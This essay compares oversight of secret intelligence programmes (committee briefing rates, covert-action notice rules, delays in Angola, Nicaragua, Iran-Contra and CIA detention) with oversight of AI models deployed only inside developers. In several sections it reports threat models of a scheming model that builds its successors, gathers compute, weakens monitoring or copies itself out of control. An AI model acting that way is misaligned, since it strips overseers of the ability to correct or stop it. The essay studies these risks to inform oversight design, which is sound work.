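# Whether Secret Oversight Can Keep Up with Fast AI Progress Inside a Developer

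## Secret programmes, their overseers, and AI used only inside its developer

In intelligence oversight, a small body whose members are cleared to see classified material checks secret government activities. In the United States, one Senate committee and one House committee do most of this work. Some writers on AI governance now want a similar arrangement for advanced AI that a company uses only for its own work, where customers, journalists and independent researchers cannot examine it. Whether this would work for AI depends heavily on how quickly overseers can act. The congressional committees rely on periodic briefings, a yearly budget bill and, when something has gone wrong, investigations that can last years, while AI capabilities inside a company might change greatly within months or weeks.

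### Why a few cleared people do the checking

Reporters read a road-building department's contracts, people it has harmed sue it, interest groups lobby against its plans, and voters can punish the politicians in charge. Intelligence agencies face much less of this scrutiny, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counts the courts among the weak checks on them. Drawing on experience as a Senate adviser on intelligence, Ross (2018) concludes in *At a Crossroads, Part II* that this leaves only the congressional committees with both the access and the mandate to catch a mistake, apart from a few inspectors general and occasional reviews by Congress's audit office.

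Congress was slow to take on oversight of secret intelligence work. According to the Senate Historical Office's *The Senate Creates the Select Committee on Intelligence* (2026), two Senate subcommittees oversaw the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) from the late 1940s. They met rarely, usually with only the chairman and the agency's director present, and kept no record. Their members mostly preferred not to know what the agency was doing. In 1953 Senator Mike Mansfield proposed a dedicated committee. He accepted that the CIA needed secrecy, but worried that secrecy beyond question would invite abuse. The Senate rejected the idea in 1956, by 59 votes to 27. In December 1974 the New York Times, rather than the subcommittees, exposed a CIA operation against antiwar and civil rights activists inside the United States. After a long inquiry under Frank Church, the Senate created its 15-member Select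 Committee on Intelligence on 19 May 1976. The House set up its counterpart in 1977.

The agencies now have a legal duty to keep both committees "fully and currently informed", as the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* (2018) explains. That duty also covers significant activities the agencies are still planning. Everyone else has to rely on the committees' account of what they find. CNAS (2019), a security think tank in Washington, describes the committees as a proxy for the two full chambers. The public meeting list of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence has entries such as "Closed Briefing: Intelligence Matters", with a date and an hour.

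The overseers are few, and they depend on the people they oversee. Mary Sturtevant, then on the Senate committee's staff, wrote in 1992 that they were "especially reliant on information provided by the very Community we hope to oversee" (quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *A Candid Look at the Senate Intelligence Committee*, 2013). About a dozen full-time budget staff served both chambers, and they focused on new programmes and left most continuing ones unexamined. A quarter of a century later, Ross found little improvement. The number of staff with access to any one sensitive issue was often in single digits, and the executive branch often decided alone who would be told what. The House committee had a budget of $3.8 million to oversee agencies that spent more than $70 billion.

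Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has a statutory right to highly classified material and hears evidence in closed session, according to *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), but the Prime Minister reviews its report before a redacted version is published. The head of the government that runs the agencies therefore helps decide what their overseers may publish. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Intelligence Oversight in Congress* (2019) treats this as a general weakness of parliamentary systems, in which the executive and the legislature are fused. The American separation of powers makes independent oversight feasible, at least in principle.

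### Models that outsiders cannot see

Internal deployment is a developer's use of an AI model for its own work, before or without any public release. The model may write the company's code, run experiments, produce training data for its successors or test other models. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) prefer a wider definition that also includes publicly available models when they do such sensitive work in-house. That definition is sensible for a disclosure rule, but a model that nobody outside the developer has ever used is harder to oversee.

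When a product is on the market, users complain about it, researchers probe it, reporters write about it and competitors take it apart, whether or not its maker likes it. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that internal use produces none of these signals, so information leaves the company only when the company chooses to release it. An internal system is also harder to describe accurately. Without customers who need a stable version, a developer can retrain and reconnect it continuously, and an accurate description from March may be wrong by May. Staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the training to refuse harmful requests, and they may let a system change experimental code or launch training runs.

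The best-known treatment of the subject is *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. It argues that a developer might keep its best systems to itself for long periods, perhaps permanently. AI researchers are a developer's scarcest and most expensive labour, and a model that can do their work may be worth more inside the company than on sale, where rivals could use it too. The report describes two dangers that could follow. The first is that a model covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend is given the job of building its own successors, and uses it to gather computing power and weaken the monitoring. The second is that the small group of people who control an obedient model could turn its abilities against an elected government.

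Outsiders may not be able to see either danger. Governments can watch for new data centres and large purchases of chips, but progress that comes from better software requires neither. Stix and colleagues also argue that developers have a strong incentive to use each new system for research as soon as it outperforms the last, which leaves little time for anyone to test it before the next one arrives.

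The report illustrates the pace with a short calculation. Suppose algorithms improve so that each year a developer needs only a third of the computing power for the same result. Efficiency then grows as 3^t, with t in years. If AI researchers raise the yearly factor from 3 to 9, the developer makes a year's worth of the old progress when 9^t = 3, so t = 1/2, or six months. The report calls this a tripling of the rate, but for exponential growth it is a doubling. Tripling the rate would require a yearly factor of 27, and the same progress would then take four months. In either case the speed-up is an assumption, and the calculation shows only what would follow from it.

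Stix and colleagues had little evidence to work from in April 2025, as they acknowledged. They knew that OpenAI had used GPT-4 internally for six months before its release, and that an Anthropic employee claimed to have had a model as capable as ChatGPT half a year before ChatGPT came out. They inferred much of what they wrote about safeguards and permissions. They recommended that companies test for covert scheming before internal use, restrict who may use which system, set up an internal oversight board and a technical team to enforce its decisions, and draw up emergency plans with governments. Their proposal closest to intelligence oversight was that developers share information about capabilities, test results and safety measures with cleared staff and relevant government agencies.

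### What has changed since April 2025

Legislators have begun to cover internal use explicitly. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, both require developers to send regulators quarterly summaries about it. Kwon and Casper find this coverage weak because regulators don't receive the underlying test data, no independent party verifies the summaries, and neither law defines which changes between reports require an update. A 2025 federal bill would let regulators demand code and model weights, but its enforcement provisions apply only once a developer releases a system. In April 2026, Charnock and colleagues still described outside oversight of internal deployment as limited.

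There is now direct evidence that developers use AI models internally that they have not released to the public. Anthropic has disclosed that its staff widely used its Mythos model during the later stages of the model's development, and estimated that it made them four times as productive on average. *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (Digital Journal, 2026) reported that Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public in September 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described a debate at both companies in November about reserving future frontier models for internal use. According to Mills's sources, who are anonymous but number more than two dozen, the two companies already have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Some of the evidence is public, including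 an Anthropic mathematician's proof of the Riemann hypothesis using an unreleased research version of Claude.

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research expected companies to withhold models for commercial advantage, whereas the employees in Mills's account want to withhold them because they are dangerous. The effect on outsiders is the same. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and Mills attributes a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to unreleased models. Apollo Research has since concluded that tests of a finished model come too late to catch such incidents. It now argues for embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a developer with access close to an employee's.

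*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a US-led partnership of governments and companies that would build frontier AI under very strict security, and lists congressional and judicial oversight among the possible remedies for the drawbacks of this approach. Such a project would be a secret programme in the full sense, and the existing committees would be the obvious choice to oversee it.

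### Fast takeoff, and a watchman's rounds

A fast takeoff is a rise in AI capabilities from roughly human level to far beyond it within months or weeks, driven by AI doing AI research. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes how this could happen. A company's models take over the work of its researchers and find better training methods, which produce a model that is a better researcher and finds the next improvements sooner. The main delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months, although refining an existing model takes much less time. Progress keeps accelerating only if each doubling of research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency. Otherwise, progress jumps once and then slows as improvements become harder to find. Davidson and colleagues thought it about as likely as not that software alone would meet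 this condition.

To judge whether an overseer could keep up with such a process, it helps to separate several lengths of time that are easily confused. Suppose a night watchman walks round a warehouse every hour, on the hour. At 1:10 a cable behind some shelves begins to smoulder, and smoke seeps into the aisle. A clerk working late smells it at 1:20, but assumes somebody is burning rubbish outside and tells nobody. The watchman reaches the aisle at 2:00 and calls the fire brigade, which has water on the fire by 2:25. At 2:30 the flames would have reached a store of solvent, and no brigade could have saved the building.

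| Term | Meaning | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Look interval | The time between two occasions on which an overseer learns the state of what it oversees | 60 minutes |
| Detection delay | The time between an event and the moment anyone, inside or outside the developer, notices it | 10 minutes, until the clerk smells smoke |
| Reaction time | The time from an overseer's first knowledge of a problem to the moment a measure against it takes effect | 25 minutes, from 2:00 to 2:25 |
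| Decisive change | A change after which an overseer's intervention can no longer alter the outcome that matters | The solvent catches fire at 2:30 |
| Warning window | The time between the first sign an overseer could have seen and the decisive change | 80 minutes, from 1:10 to 2:30 |

The warehouse survives partly by luck. If the smoke had started just after a round, the watchman would have needed almost 60 minutes to find it and the brigade another 25 to act, which is more than the 80 available. With fires starting at random moments, hourly rounds would save the building about eleven times in twelve, and half-hourly rounds would save it every time. If the solvent were next to the cable, the window would shrink to 20 minutes and no schedule of rounds would help, because the brigade alone needs 25. The clerk could have saved 40 minutes by telephoning. These figures also assume that the watchman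 can enter every aisle. Sturtevant's account of the Senate committee gives some reason to doubt that overseers of secret programmes have equivalent access.

It is unclear whether a body that looks periodically and decides collectively can act before a decisive change. Inside an AI developer, that change might come when a model has copied itself beyond anyone's control, or when a few people hold capabilities that nobody can take back from them. Overseers who rely on a quarterly summary look about once every three months, which is roughly the time it takes to train a new leading model. They are also likely to react more slowly than a watchman, since a committee has to meet, understand what it has heard, agree on a response and then, usually, get somebody else to carry it out.

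If overseers cannot keep up, a government could give them standing access, a permanent right to see people, systems and records on any day without asking for a briefing. This would shorten the look interval. Or it could lengthen the warning window by imposing a waiting period, a fixed time after a model is trained during which the developer may not use it to build more capable models.

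## How often classified overseers look at a secret programme

American law does not set how often most secret programmes must report to their overseers. The agencies' duty to keep the two congressional committees "fully and currently informed" is continuous. The President must also report illegal intelligence activity "promptly", but the U.S. Code sets no deadline in days. The committees cannot veto a significant new activity, so an agency may start it once it has told them. The law has more exact rules for covert action and money.

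### Covert action

Covert action is an attempt by the government to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding its own part in it. The definition leaves out activities meant mainly to gather intelligence, so a wiretapping programme or a spy satellite falls under the looser general duty.

The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* requires the President to approve a written "finding" that a covert action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency the President may decide before the finding is written, but it must be written within 48 hours. This deadline does not apply to notifying Congress. The finding goes to both committees in writing, as soon as possible after approval and before the action begins. A significant change to an approved action requires the same notice, and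 since 2010 the law has listed factors for judging significance, including the risk to life, the money involved and any need for wider authority. The state laws on internal AI use have no such list.

One exception to this sequence applies in "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States", when the President may give the finding to only eight people: the chair and senior minority member of each committee, and the leaders of both parties in both chambers. The other committee members learn that a restricted notice exists and receive a general description. After 180 days the President must either show them the finding or send the eight leaders a new statement of reasons for withholding it. The law does not limit how many times the President can do this, so the other members might never see the details while the programme lasts.

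The President may also give no notice beforehand, but must then inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. That phrase comes from a 1974 statute that did not define it (Congressional Research Service, 2006). When Congress rewrote the rules in the early 1990s, President George H. W. Bush objected to its attempt to explain the phrase, according to a Senate Intelligence Committee report. Bush intended to give notice "within a few days", but claimed a constitutional right to wait longer. Congress adopted "a few days" as the proper meaning, but conceded that it could not rule out a longer wait by statute.

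Once a covert action is running, the Senate committee's own rules require its staff director to make sure that covert action programmes are considered once a quarter. The committee therefore gets a written report on each programme every three months, and its staff meet intelligence officials to question them about it. Members hold hearings on these programmes only "periodically". The quarterly review is a great improvement on the notices that the Congressional Research Service (2019) describes from an earlier period, which were oral, often cursory, and given only to the committees' leaders and one or two senior staff. It is also the only part of the American system in which every programme of a given kind has a known look interval, which is about three months for the staff.

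### The yearly budget

Agencies may spend money on an intelligence activity only if Congress has specifically authorised it, apart from a few exceptions that require notice to the committees. The intelligence committees write a yearly authorisation act that sets amounts and conditions, and the defence subcommittees of the two appropriations committees provide the money. Because almost everything an agency does costs money, this budget process is the closest the committees come to regularly examining all secret programmes.

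The budget request for fiscal year 2026 was $81.9 billion, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). Staff called budget monitors read the agencies' classified justifications, and senior officials testify in closed hearings. The committee then prepares an annex of secret instructions to the agencies and a classified schedule of amounts, which has the force of law once the act passes.

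The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report of the Select Committee on Intelligence United States Senate* (2025), which covers 2023 and 2024, gives the dates for two of these cycles. Work on the fiscal 2025 act began in early 2024. The committee sent its bill to the Senate on 3 June, and the President signed the final version on 23 December, twelve weeks after the fiscal year started. The previous year's act became law on 22 December 2023.

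An agency that thought of a new programme in April 2024, just after that year's budget request, would normally have included it in the request of early 2025. The authorisation for that request became law in December 2025, 20 months after the idea. The agency could have started sooner by moving money from another activity or, at the CIA, by drawing on a contingency reserve. It must notify the committees of either step, so they can learn of a new programme before the next budget.

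Congress does not always complete the authorisation cycle on time. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report of the Select Committee on Intelligence United States Senate* (2021) records that the authorisation acts for fiscal years 2018 and 2019 were not passed until December 2019, after both years had ended. The committee continued its oversight and drafted bills in the meantime, but for two years its conclusions lacked the force of an authorisation act.

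### How often the committees meet

The intelligence committees meet more often than they review the budget. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Rules of Procedure of the Select Committee on Intelligence* make Tuesday the regular meeting day whenever the Senate is in session. The chair can call extra meetings, and five members can demand one in writing. The House Intelligence Committee's *Rules of Procedure for the Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence* (2019) set a less frequent default, the first Thursday of each month, which the chair could change.

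The Lugar Center, which tracks congressional oversight, finds that the Senate Intelligence Committee usually meets in closed session twice a week for about two hours. The committee's public calendar suggests a somewhat lower average. It lists 20 meetings, 18 of them closed briefings, between 4 November 2025 and 18 March 2026, a little over 19 weeks. The committee held two closed briefings in six of those weeks, usually on Tuesday and Wednesday afternoons, and its longest break was three weeks.

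Counts over longer periods are harder to interpret. The committee reported 102 on-the-record interviews, meetings, briefings and hearings for 2019 and 2020, and the same number for 2023 and 2024. It classed 86 of them as oversight hearings in 2019 and 2020, but only 25 in 2023 and 2024. Because the total did not change and the committee now lists most of its closed sessions as briefings, the difference probably reflects labelling more than effort. The Lugar Center, which uses a different counting method, found 91 hearings in 2019 and 2020, down from 146 in the previous two years. The 2019 and 2020 figures also include witness interviews for the committee's investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election, and the pandemic disrupted the committee's work in 2020. Overall, the committee holds about one recorded event a week and many more off the record.

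The staff are in touch with the agencies far more often. The Lugar Center reports that they call their work "daily oversight". According to an article in Just Security, an online forum on national security law, the agencies and their four main committees have hundreds of exchanges a year, counting written reports, briefings, phone calls and hearings. Some of these are scheduled, such as the quarterly briefings on security clearance reforms that officials have given congressional committees since 2016. The Senate committee also receives hundreds of messages a year from whistleblowers and other complainants, any of which might alert it to a problem between briefings.

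| Occasion | Legal deadline | Usual interval | Who attends or receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| New covert action, or a significant change to one | In writing, before it starts | Whenever one arises | Both intelligence committees |
| Restricted notice of covert action | Before it starts; fresh reasons every 180 days | Whenever the President invokes it | Eight congressional leaders; other committee members get a general description |
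| Covert action begun without notice | "In a timely fashion" | Unspecified; Congress expects a few days | Both intelligence committees |
| Review of running covert actions | None in statute; a Senate committee rule requires it | Three months | Committee staff and intelligence officials; members at occasional hearings |
| Other intelligence activities | "Fully and currently informed"; "promptly" if illegal | No fixed interval | Both intelligence committees |
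| Authorisation | Before an agency spends the money, with exceptions | One year, usually finished in December | Members, budget staff and senior officials in closed hearings |
| Appropriation | Before an agency spends the money | One year | Defence subcommittees of both appropriations committees |
| Regular Senate committee meeting | Tuesdays in session, under committee rules | About a week | Members, staff and invited officials |

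### How often any one programme comes up

How often a committee looks at a particular programme depends on how many others it has to cover in the same hours, so a committee that meets every week does not look at every programme every week.

The Senate committee's reports suggest how unevenly it spends its time. In 2023 and 2024 it held at least 16 formal hearings and briefings on the threat from Russia. It held two hearings on North Korea, though it also had other contacts with the agencies about that country. In 2017 and 2018, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2019), members had at least monthly briefings and discussions on the Middle East, but held one hearing on foreign investment and national security and several on closely related topics. Much of this work concerns what other countries are doing. Senators may learn a good deal about Russia from a briefing on the war in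 Ukraine, but very little about the American programme that collected the intelligence.

The committee does not publish how often it examines each programme, so only a rough calculation is possible. The intelligence community has 18 member agencies. Suppose that each runs ten programmes important enough for senators to examine, which makes 180. Suppose also that the committee holds 50 closed sessions a year, roughly the rate on its calendar, and spends half of them on events abroad. That leaves 25 sessions for programmes. The average look interval is the number of programmes divided by the number examined each year:

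look interval = 180 ÷ 25 = 7.2 years

If the members cover three programmes in a session, the interval between looks at each programme falls to 2.4 years. If each agency has its own staff member, who holds one serious meeting a week about one of the agency's ten programmes, the staff look at each programme every ten weeks. Only the number of agencies and the rate of meetings come from the committee's records; the other figures are assumptions.

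A sensible committee would examine some programmes more often than others. Members could examine the same six programmes every quarter, which would take 24 of the 25 sessions and leave the other 174 programmes to the staff and the budget review. A secret AI project would very likely be among the six. To hear about it every week, however, members would have to devote all 25 sessions to it, plus another 25 that would otherwise cover events abroad.

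A new body that oversaw only AI would avoid most of this competition. If it held 50 sessions a year and oversaw five developers, it could give each developer ten sessions, or one about every five weeks. If a developer had several important projects under way, each project would still wait longer than that between reviews, unless the overseers covered them all in one session.

A committee can meet often and still struggle to see some parts of an agency. In its report on 2023 and 2024, the Senate Intelligence Committee complained, as it had before, that it was "hampered" in overseeing cyber activities that the agencies carry out jointly with the military's Cyber Command. The committee's most thorough examinations are also few and slow. A dedicated staff team spent 18 months in 2021 and 2022 studying a single counterintelligence centre, and work with the centre on the study's 17 recommendations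 continued over the next two years.

The article in Just Security argues that existing contacts give overseers too much detail and too little understanding. It concerns AI that the agencies use themselves, which does not develop through fixed milestones as a satellite or a building does. Committee staff usually follow one agency each, and the article recommends that they specialise by function instead, so that some become experts in AI across all agencies. It also recommends formal closed briefings on high-priority AI projects twice a year, informal talks between staff and project leaders twice a year, and an annual review of AI spending wherever Congress grants money for longer than a year. If the briefings and talks alternated, overseers would hear about a project every three months.

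The article mainly aims to help the agencies adopt AI faster, and it urges committees to focus on strategy, as a company's board does, and leave daily operations alone. Even so, its proposal was written with AI's pace in mind, and the proposed interval is still the one the Senate committee already uses for covert action.

### When nobody is looking

Averages also don't show long breaks between meetings. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence listed a closed briefing on 30 July 2025 and the next on 4 September, a gap of five weeks over the summer recess. Its staff kept working and its chair could have called the members back, so the gap was due to habit and travel.

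Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has had much longer interruptions. Its nine members, drawn from both Houses, usually meet about once a week while Parliament sits, and the committee must by law report every year. But it ceases to exist when Parliament dissolves for an election, and its work cannot resume until the new Parliament appoints a new committee.

In October 2019 the committee sent the Prime Minister a report on Russian activity in Britain. Parliament dissolved on 6 November with the report still unpublished. The election took place in December, but the new committee did not meet until July 2020. It published the report within days, nine months after its predecessors had submitted it. Overseers on a quarterly schedule would have missed at least two reviews in a row between the dissolution and the new committee's first meeting. The committee's next annual report covered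 two years. After the 2024 election, Britain again had no committee for about half a year.

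## How long overseers have taken to act once something was wrong

After overseers learn of a secret programme, somebody must still decide what to do and somebody must carry out the decision. For four American covert operations, the public record gives enough dates to measure how long this took: when the activity began, when any overseer first knew of it, when somebody decided to act, and when the decision took effect. The overseers' reaction time excludes the period before any of them knew, because deciding faster would not have shortened it.

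### Angola, 1975

Angola was due to become independent from Portugal on 11 November 1975, and three armed movements were competing to govern it. The Soviet Union and Cuba backed one, the MPLA. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1975) records that in July President Gerald Ford and Henry Kissinger, his Secretary of State and national security adviser, discussed how much to spend on secret support for the other two, the FNLA and UNITA.

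Some members of Congress knew about the CIA's covert action in Angola almost at once. Neither intelligence committee existed yet, so the CIA reported covert action to six other committees. *SFRC* (1975), a one-page State Department letter of 24 July, describes a call the day before in which a Senate aide said that the CIA had already briefed members of the Foreign Relations Committee. On 28 July, Senator Dick Clark's subcommittee on Africa questioned Deputy Secretary of State Robert Ingersoll behind closed doors for an hour and three-quarters. In *SFRC Subcommittee Hearing on Angola* (1975), Ingersoll told Kissinger that the senators present already knew what the CIA had told their colleagues.

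The operation was moving quickly by then. The 40 Committee, a group of senior officials who approved covert action, met on 8 August. Kissinger called the CIA's first two weeks of work "phenomenal", according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1975) of that meeting. By 20 August the CIA had spent most of the money the committee had authorised. That day, according to the State Department's minutes, Kissinger asked whether Congress was causing problems. CIA director William Colby said no, although some members "said they didn't like it". Colby was more worried about a leak.

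Kissinger and Clark later disagreed about why these members had let the operation continue. At a January 1976 hearing, published in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *U.S. Involvement in Civil War in Angola* (1976), Kissinger said officials had briefed eight committees on 24 occasions and found no basic opposition. Clark replied that, as far as he knew, nobody had told the members that officials wanted their opinion. Officials could later cite a member's failure to object on the spot as consent. Kissinger conceded that there "could have been a misunderstanding". Joseph Biden, who also sat on the subcommittee, complained that officials had changed the operation's stated objectives three times. More than half of the briefings on Kissinger's own list took place in December.

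By that time Ford had approved the last of the operation's $31.7 million. *Letter From Director of Central Intelligence Bush* (Bush 1976) dates this approval to 28 November and the CIA's release of the money to its operations staff to 10 December. The next day Colby told the 40 Committee that he had sounded out a House subcommittee on further spending. According to the State Department's minutes, he had expected "to be ridden out on a rail" and was surprised by how mild the subcommittee's members were.

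Eight days later, on 19 December, the Senate voted 54 to 22 to cut off the aid, through Senator John Tunney's amendment to the yearly defence spending bill. The Robert MacNeil Report's *Angola*, a television programme broadcast after the vote, traced the dispute to the recent disclosure that the CIA had secretly supplied some $33 million in arms and equipment. Many members feared another Vietnam. The operation had changed little in those eight days, but far more legislators and voters now knew about it.

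The House agreed to the amendment on 27 January 1976, and Ford signed the bill on 9 February. The CIA then cancelled its arms flights and recruitment, and set aside $3.8 million to feed, clothe, shelter and resettle the two movements' followers.

The Senate voted 149 days after the Senate aide's telephone call, and the remaining steps took another 52 days. Congress therefore needed 201 days in a case that counts as fast. Even then, it mainly kept the operation from growing. According to Clark, the amendment blocked $9 million, and the administration had wanted $28 million more. Kissinger thought Congress had acted too soon, because the Soviet airlift had paused on 9 December while diplomats looked for a settlement, and the Cubans more than doubled their forces after the vote.

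### Nicaragua, 1982

Congress acted faster over Nicaragua. By December 1981 the United States was supporting the contras, armed opponents of the country's left-wing Sandinista government, according to the *Report of the Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair* (1987). The Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022) describes how Newsweek exposed the CIA's role on 8 November 1982, and how Edward Boland, chair of the House Intelligence Committee, responded with an amendment to a defence spending bill. The amendment barred the CIA and the Defense Department from spending money for the purpose of overthrowing Nicaragua's government. The House passed it unanimously on 8 December, and it became law on 21 December, 43 days after the article appeared.

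It is less clear when the overseers first knew. The Levin Center writes that the Reagan administration bypassed Congress when it began the operation. But the Iran-Contra committees say the CIA's aid followed presidential findings and used money that Congress had appropriated, which suggests that at least some members had heard of it before the article appeared. If so, they took longer than 43 days to act, and the article mainly made the matter urgent.

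Timing helped Congress in both cases. Legislators attached each amendment to a defence spending bill that was close to passing in December, so the president could not veto the amendment without holding up the military's money. If the Newsweek article had appeared in February, Boland might have had to wait most of a year for an equally good opportunity.

The operation continued after the quick law, which forbade helping the contras for one purpose, so the CIA could still help them for others. When Congress later cut off military aid altogether, staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president, took over the work and paid for it with private and foreign money. The Congressional Iran-Contra committees concluded that "no notice of any kind was ever sent to Congress" about this second operation.

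### Arms for Iran, 1985 to 1987

Some of that money came from Iran. In August 1985 Israel began shipping American missiles there, hoping to free American hostages in Lebanon, and on 17 January 1986 President Ronald Reagan signed a finding that authorised direct sales. The law required the intelligence committees to be notified, but Reagan made what the Iran-Contra committees called "a deliberate decision not to notify Congress". A Lebanese magazine revealed the sales in early November, nearly ten months after the finding and fourteen months after the first shipment. On 19 November Reagan announced that he had ordered the sales to stop.

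The sales ended about two weeks after the public learned of them, before any committee had finished an inquiry. Assigning blame and making reforms took much longer. Two special committees of Congress published their joint report on 18 November 1987, a year after the exposure, and Congress rewrote the rules on covert action only in the early 1990s.

Officials facing exposure made the investigators' work harder by destroying documents and lying to Cabinet members, the public and Congress, according to the majority report as excerpted in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran-Contra Affair* (1987). The committees blamed individuals who broke the law and saw no serious defect in the law itself, which is one reason they proposed fairly modest changes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Puts Ultimate Iran Blame on Reagan*. A minority of members disagreed with much of the report. In their dissent,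 which the National Security Archive has published, they called the administration's frustration with leaks from Congress and the executive itself legitimate. Whether or not that frustration excuses the silence, any agency or company could have the same motive for telling its overseers late.

### The CIA's detention programme, 2002 to 2014

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA held suspected terrorists in secret prisons abroad and subjected some to waterboarding, sleep deprivation and other brutal methods. According to a timeline by KEYT, a Californian television station, the Justice Department declared these methods lawful in a memo dated 1 August 2002. On 4 September the CIA briefed the two leaders of the House Intelligence Committee, Porter Goss and Nancy Pelosi, in the first of 40 congressional briefings on the programme up to 2009.

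Other overseers waited much longer. Until September 2006, only the chair and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee received briefings on the CIA's detention and interrogation programme, according to the committee's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014). The other members learned of the interrogation methods on 6 September 2006, hours before President George W. Bush disclosed the programme in a speech. By then the CIA had already taken in 117 of the 119 detainees the study identified, so the full committee could not have acted in time for most of them.

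The few who knew earlier also struggled to learn more. When Bob Graham, the Senate committee's chair, asked for more information in 2002, the CIA did not respond, and its officials noted among themselves that Graham would leave the committee in January. The study also found that the CIA gave the committee's leaders inaccurate accounts of what it was doing. In late 2005, at the direction of the Vice President's office, the agency briefed selected Republican senators who were not on the committee, while most of the committee's members still knew nothing. That autumn, Senator Carl Levin proposed an independent commission. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, his proposal led some CIA officials to renew their calls to destroy videotapes of interrogations, and the agency destroyed them in November.

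Once all its members knew about the programme, Congress took about 17 months to pass a bill that would have limited the CIA to the interrogation methods in the Army's field manual. Bush vetoed it in March 2008. The new president, Barack Obama, formally ended the programme by executive order on 22 January 2009, six years and four months after the first briefing.

The Senate committee opened an inquiry into the destroyed tapes in December 2007. This led to a full study, which began in March 2009, after the programme had ended. In August 2009 the Attorney General reopened a criminal inquiry into some of the interrogations, and the committee's Republicans withdrew from the study. Chambliss, Burr and colleagues explained in *Minority Views* that many witnesses would now probably refuse to talk. The remaining staff worked mainly from documents. The committee approved the study in December 2012,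 voted in April 2014 to seek publication of a summary, and released it on 9 December 2014. Feinstein (2014), in *Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program*, wrote that the 500 published pages were backed by a classified report of 6,700 pages.

### Dividing up the delay

| Operation | Start | First knowledge by an overseer | Decision | Measure in force | Reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
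| Angola | July 1975 | By 23 July 1975 | Senate vote, 19 December 1975 | 9 February 1976 | 6½ months |
| Nicaragua | By December 1981 | 8 November 1982 at the latest | House vote, 8 December 1982 | 21 December 1982 | At least 6 weeks |
| Arms for Iran | August 1985 through Israel; direct sales from January 1986 | Early November 1986 | Reagan, by 19 November 1986 | 19 November 1986 | About 2 weeks |
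| CIA detention | 2002 | 4 September 2002 | Congress in early 2008, vetoed; Obama in January 2009 | 22 January 2009 | 6 years 4 months |

In the Iran affair, overseers knew nothing about the arms sales for ten months, or fourteen if the count starts with the Israeli shipments. The sales ended quickly once overseers found out, so nearly all the delay in stopping them came from not being told. Deliberation by Congress added no delay because Reagan ended the sales himself, and obstruction mostly slowed the later search for those responsible.

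The detention programme has the longest reaction time mainly because the clock starts with two House members who could not act alone. For four of the six years, most of their fellow overseers had not been told about it. Ordinary deliberation accounts for the 17 months Congress took to pass its ban, and the veto accounts for most of the last year. A veto is lawful, so it is not obstruction, but an overseer whose decisions need a president's signature has to allow for one. The delay caused by obstruction is difficult to measure in months, because if the CIA had answered Graham in 2002, the Senate might have acted years earlier, or its leaders might have let the programme continue.

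The study itself took 45 months to investigate and draft. Another two years passed between the committee's approval and publication, while the CIA wrote a response and then argued with the committee over what the public could read. Studies like this can correct the record and prevent a repetition, but they are far too slow to stop misconduct in progress.

Angola is the clearest example of delay that came from the legislators themselves. Senior members of Congress knew about the operation within days. Most of the 201 days passed because the members who objected did not think anyone was asking them to decide, and they could stop the operation only through an act of Congress. Officials were not always frank with them. One official told the 40 Committee in December that he would "fuzz that over" when legislators asked whether American help was going through neighbouring Zaire. Kissinger also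 wanted to keep a critical Senate aide out of the briefings, but neither practice explains much of the delay.

Of these causes of delay, only deliberation is intrinsic to committees. An agency can hide a programme from a single inspector as easily as from fifteen senators, and can shred documents before either arrives. Both problems call for better access rather than a faster committee. Deliberation took between six and seven months over Angola, 17 months over detention, and about six weeks over Nicaragua, if Boland first heard of that operation from the article.

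A body designed for the purpose would probably take less time than even these figures. The intelligence committees have no veto, so their members had to persuade both chambers and then a president. In the Angola case, that took another 52 days after the Senate had decided. A body that could issue its own orders would skip those stages, but its members would still have to notice that something was wrong and agree on what to do.

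### Why legislators arrive late

The press started the decisive phase in three of the four cases, and Loch Johnson, a political scientist who worked for the Senate's 1970s investigation of the agencies, has found the same pattern over a longer period. "It really takes a shock in the intelligence system" before members give it their full attention, Johnson said in the University of Georgia's *Congressional oversight*, after revelations in 2013 about domestic surveillance by the National Security Agency. Johnson has also compared ten such shocks since 1947 and found that oversight tended to be more energetic when media coverage was heavier. The coverage may not have caused the more energetic oversight, since a grave scandal attracts both reporters and legislators, but the Angolan vote suggests that publicity has an effect of its own.

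The origins of modern oversight also fit the theory. Members of Congress introduced some 400 bills to improve oversight between 1947 and 1974, and all failed, according to The Nation's *How the Powerful Derail Accountability*. After the New York Times exposé of December 1974, the Senate debated for only two hours before voting 82 to 4 to set up the Church inquiry.

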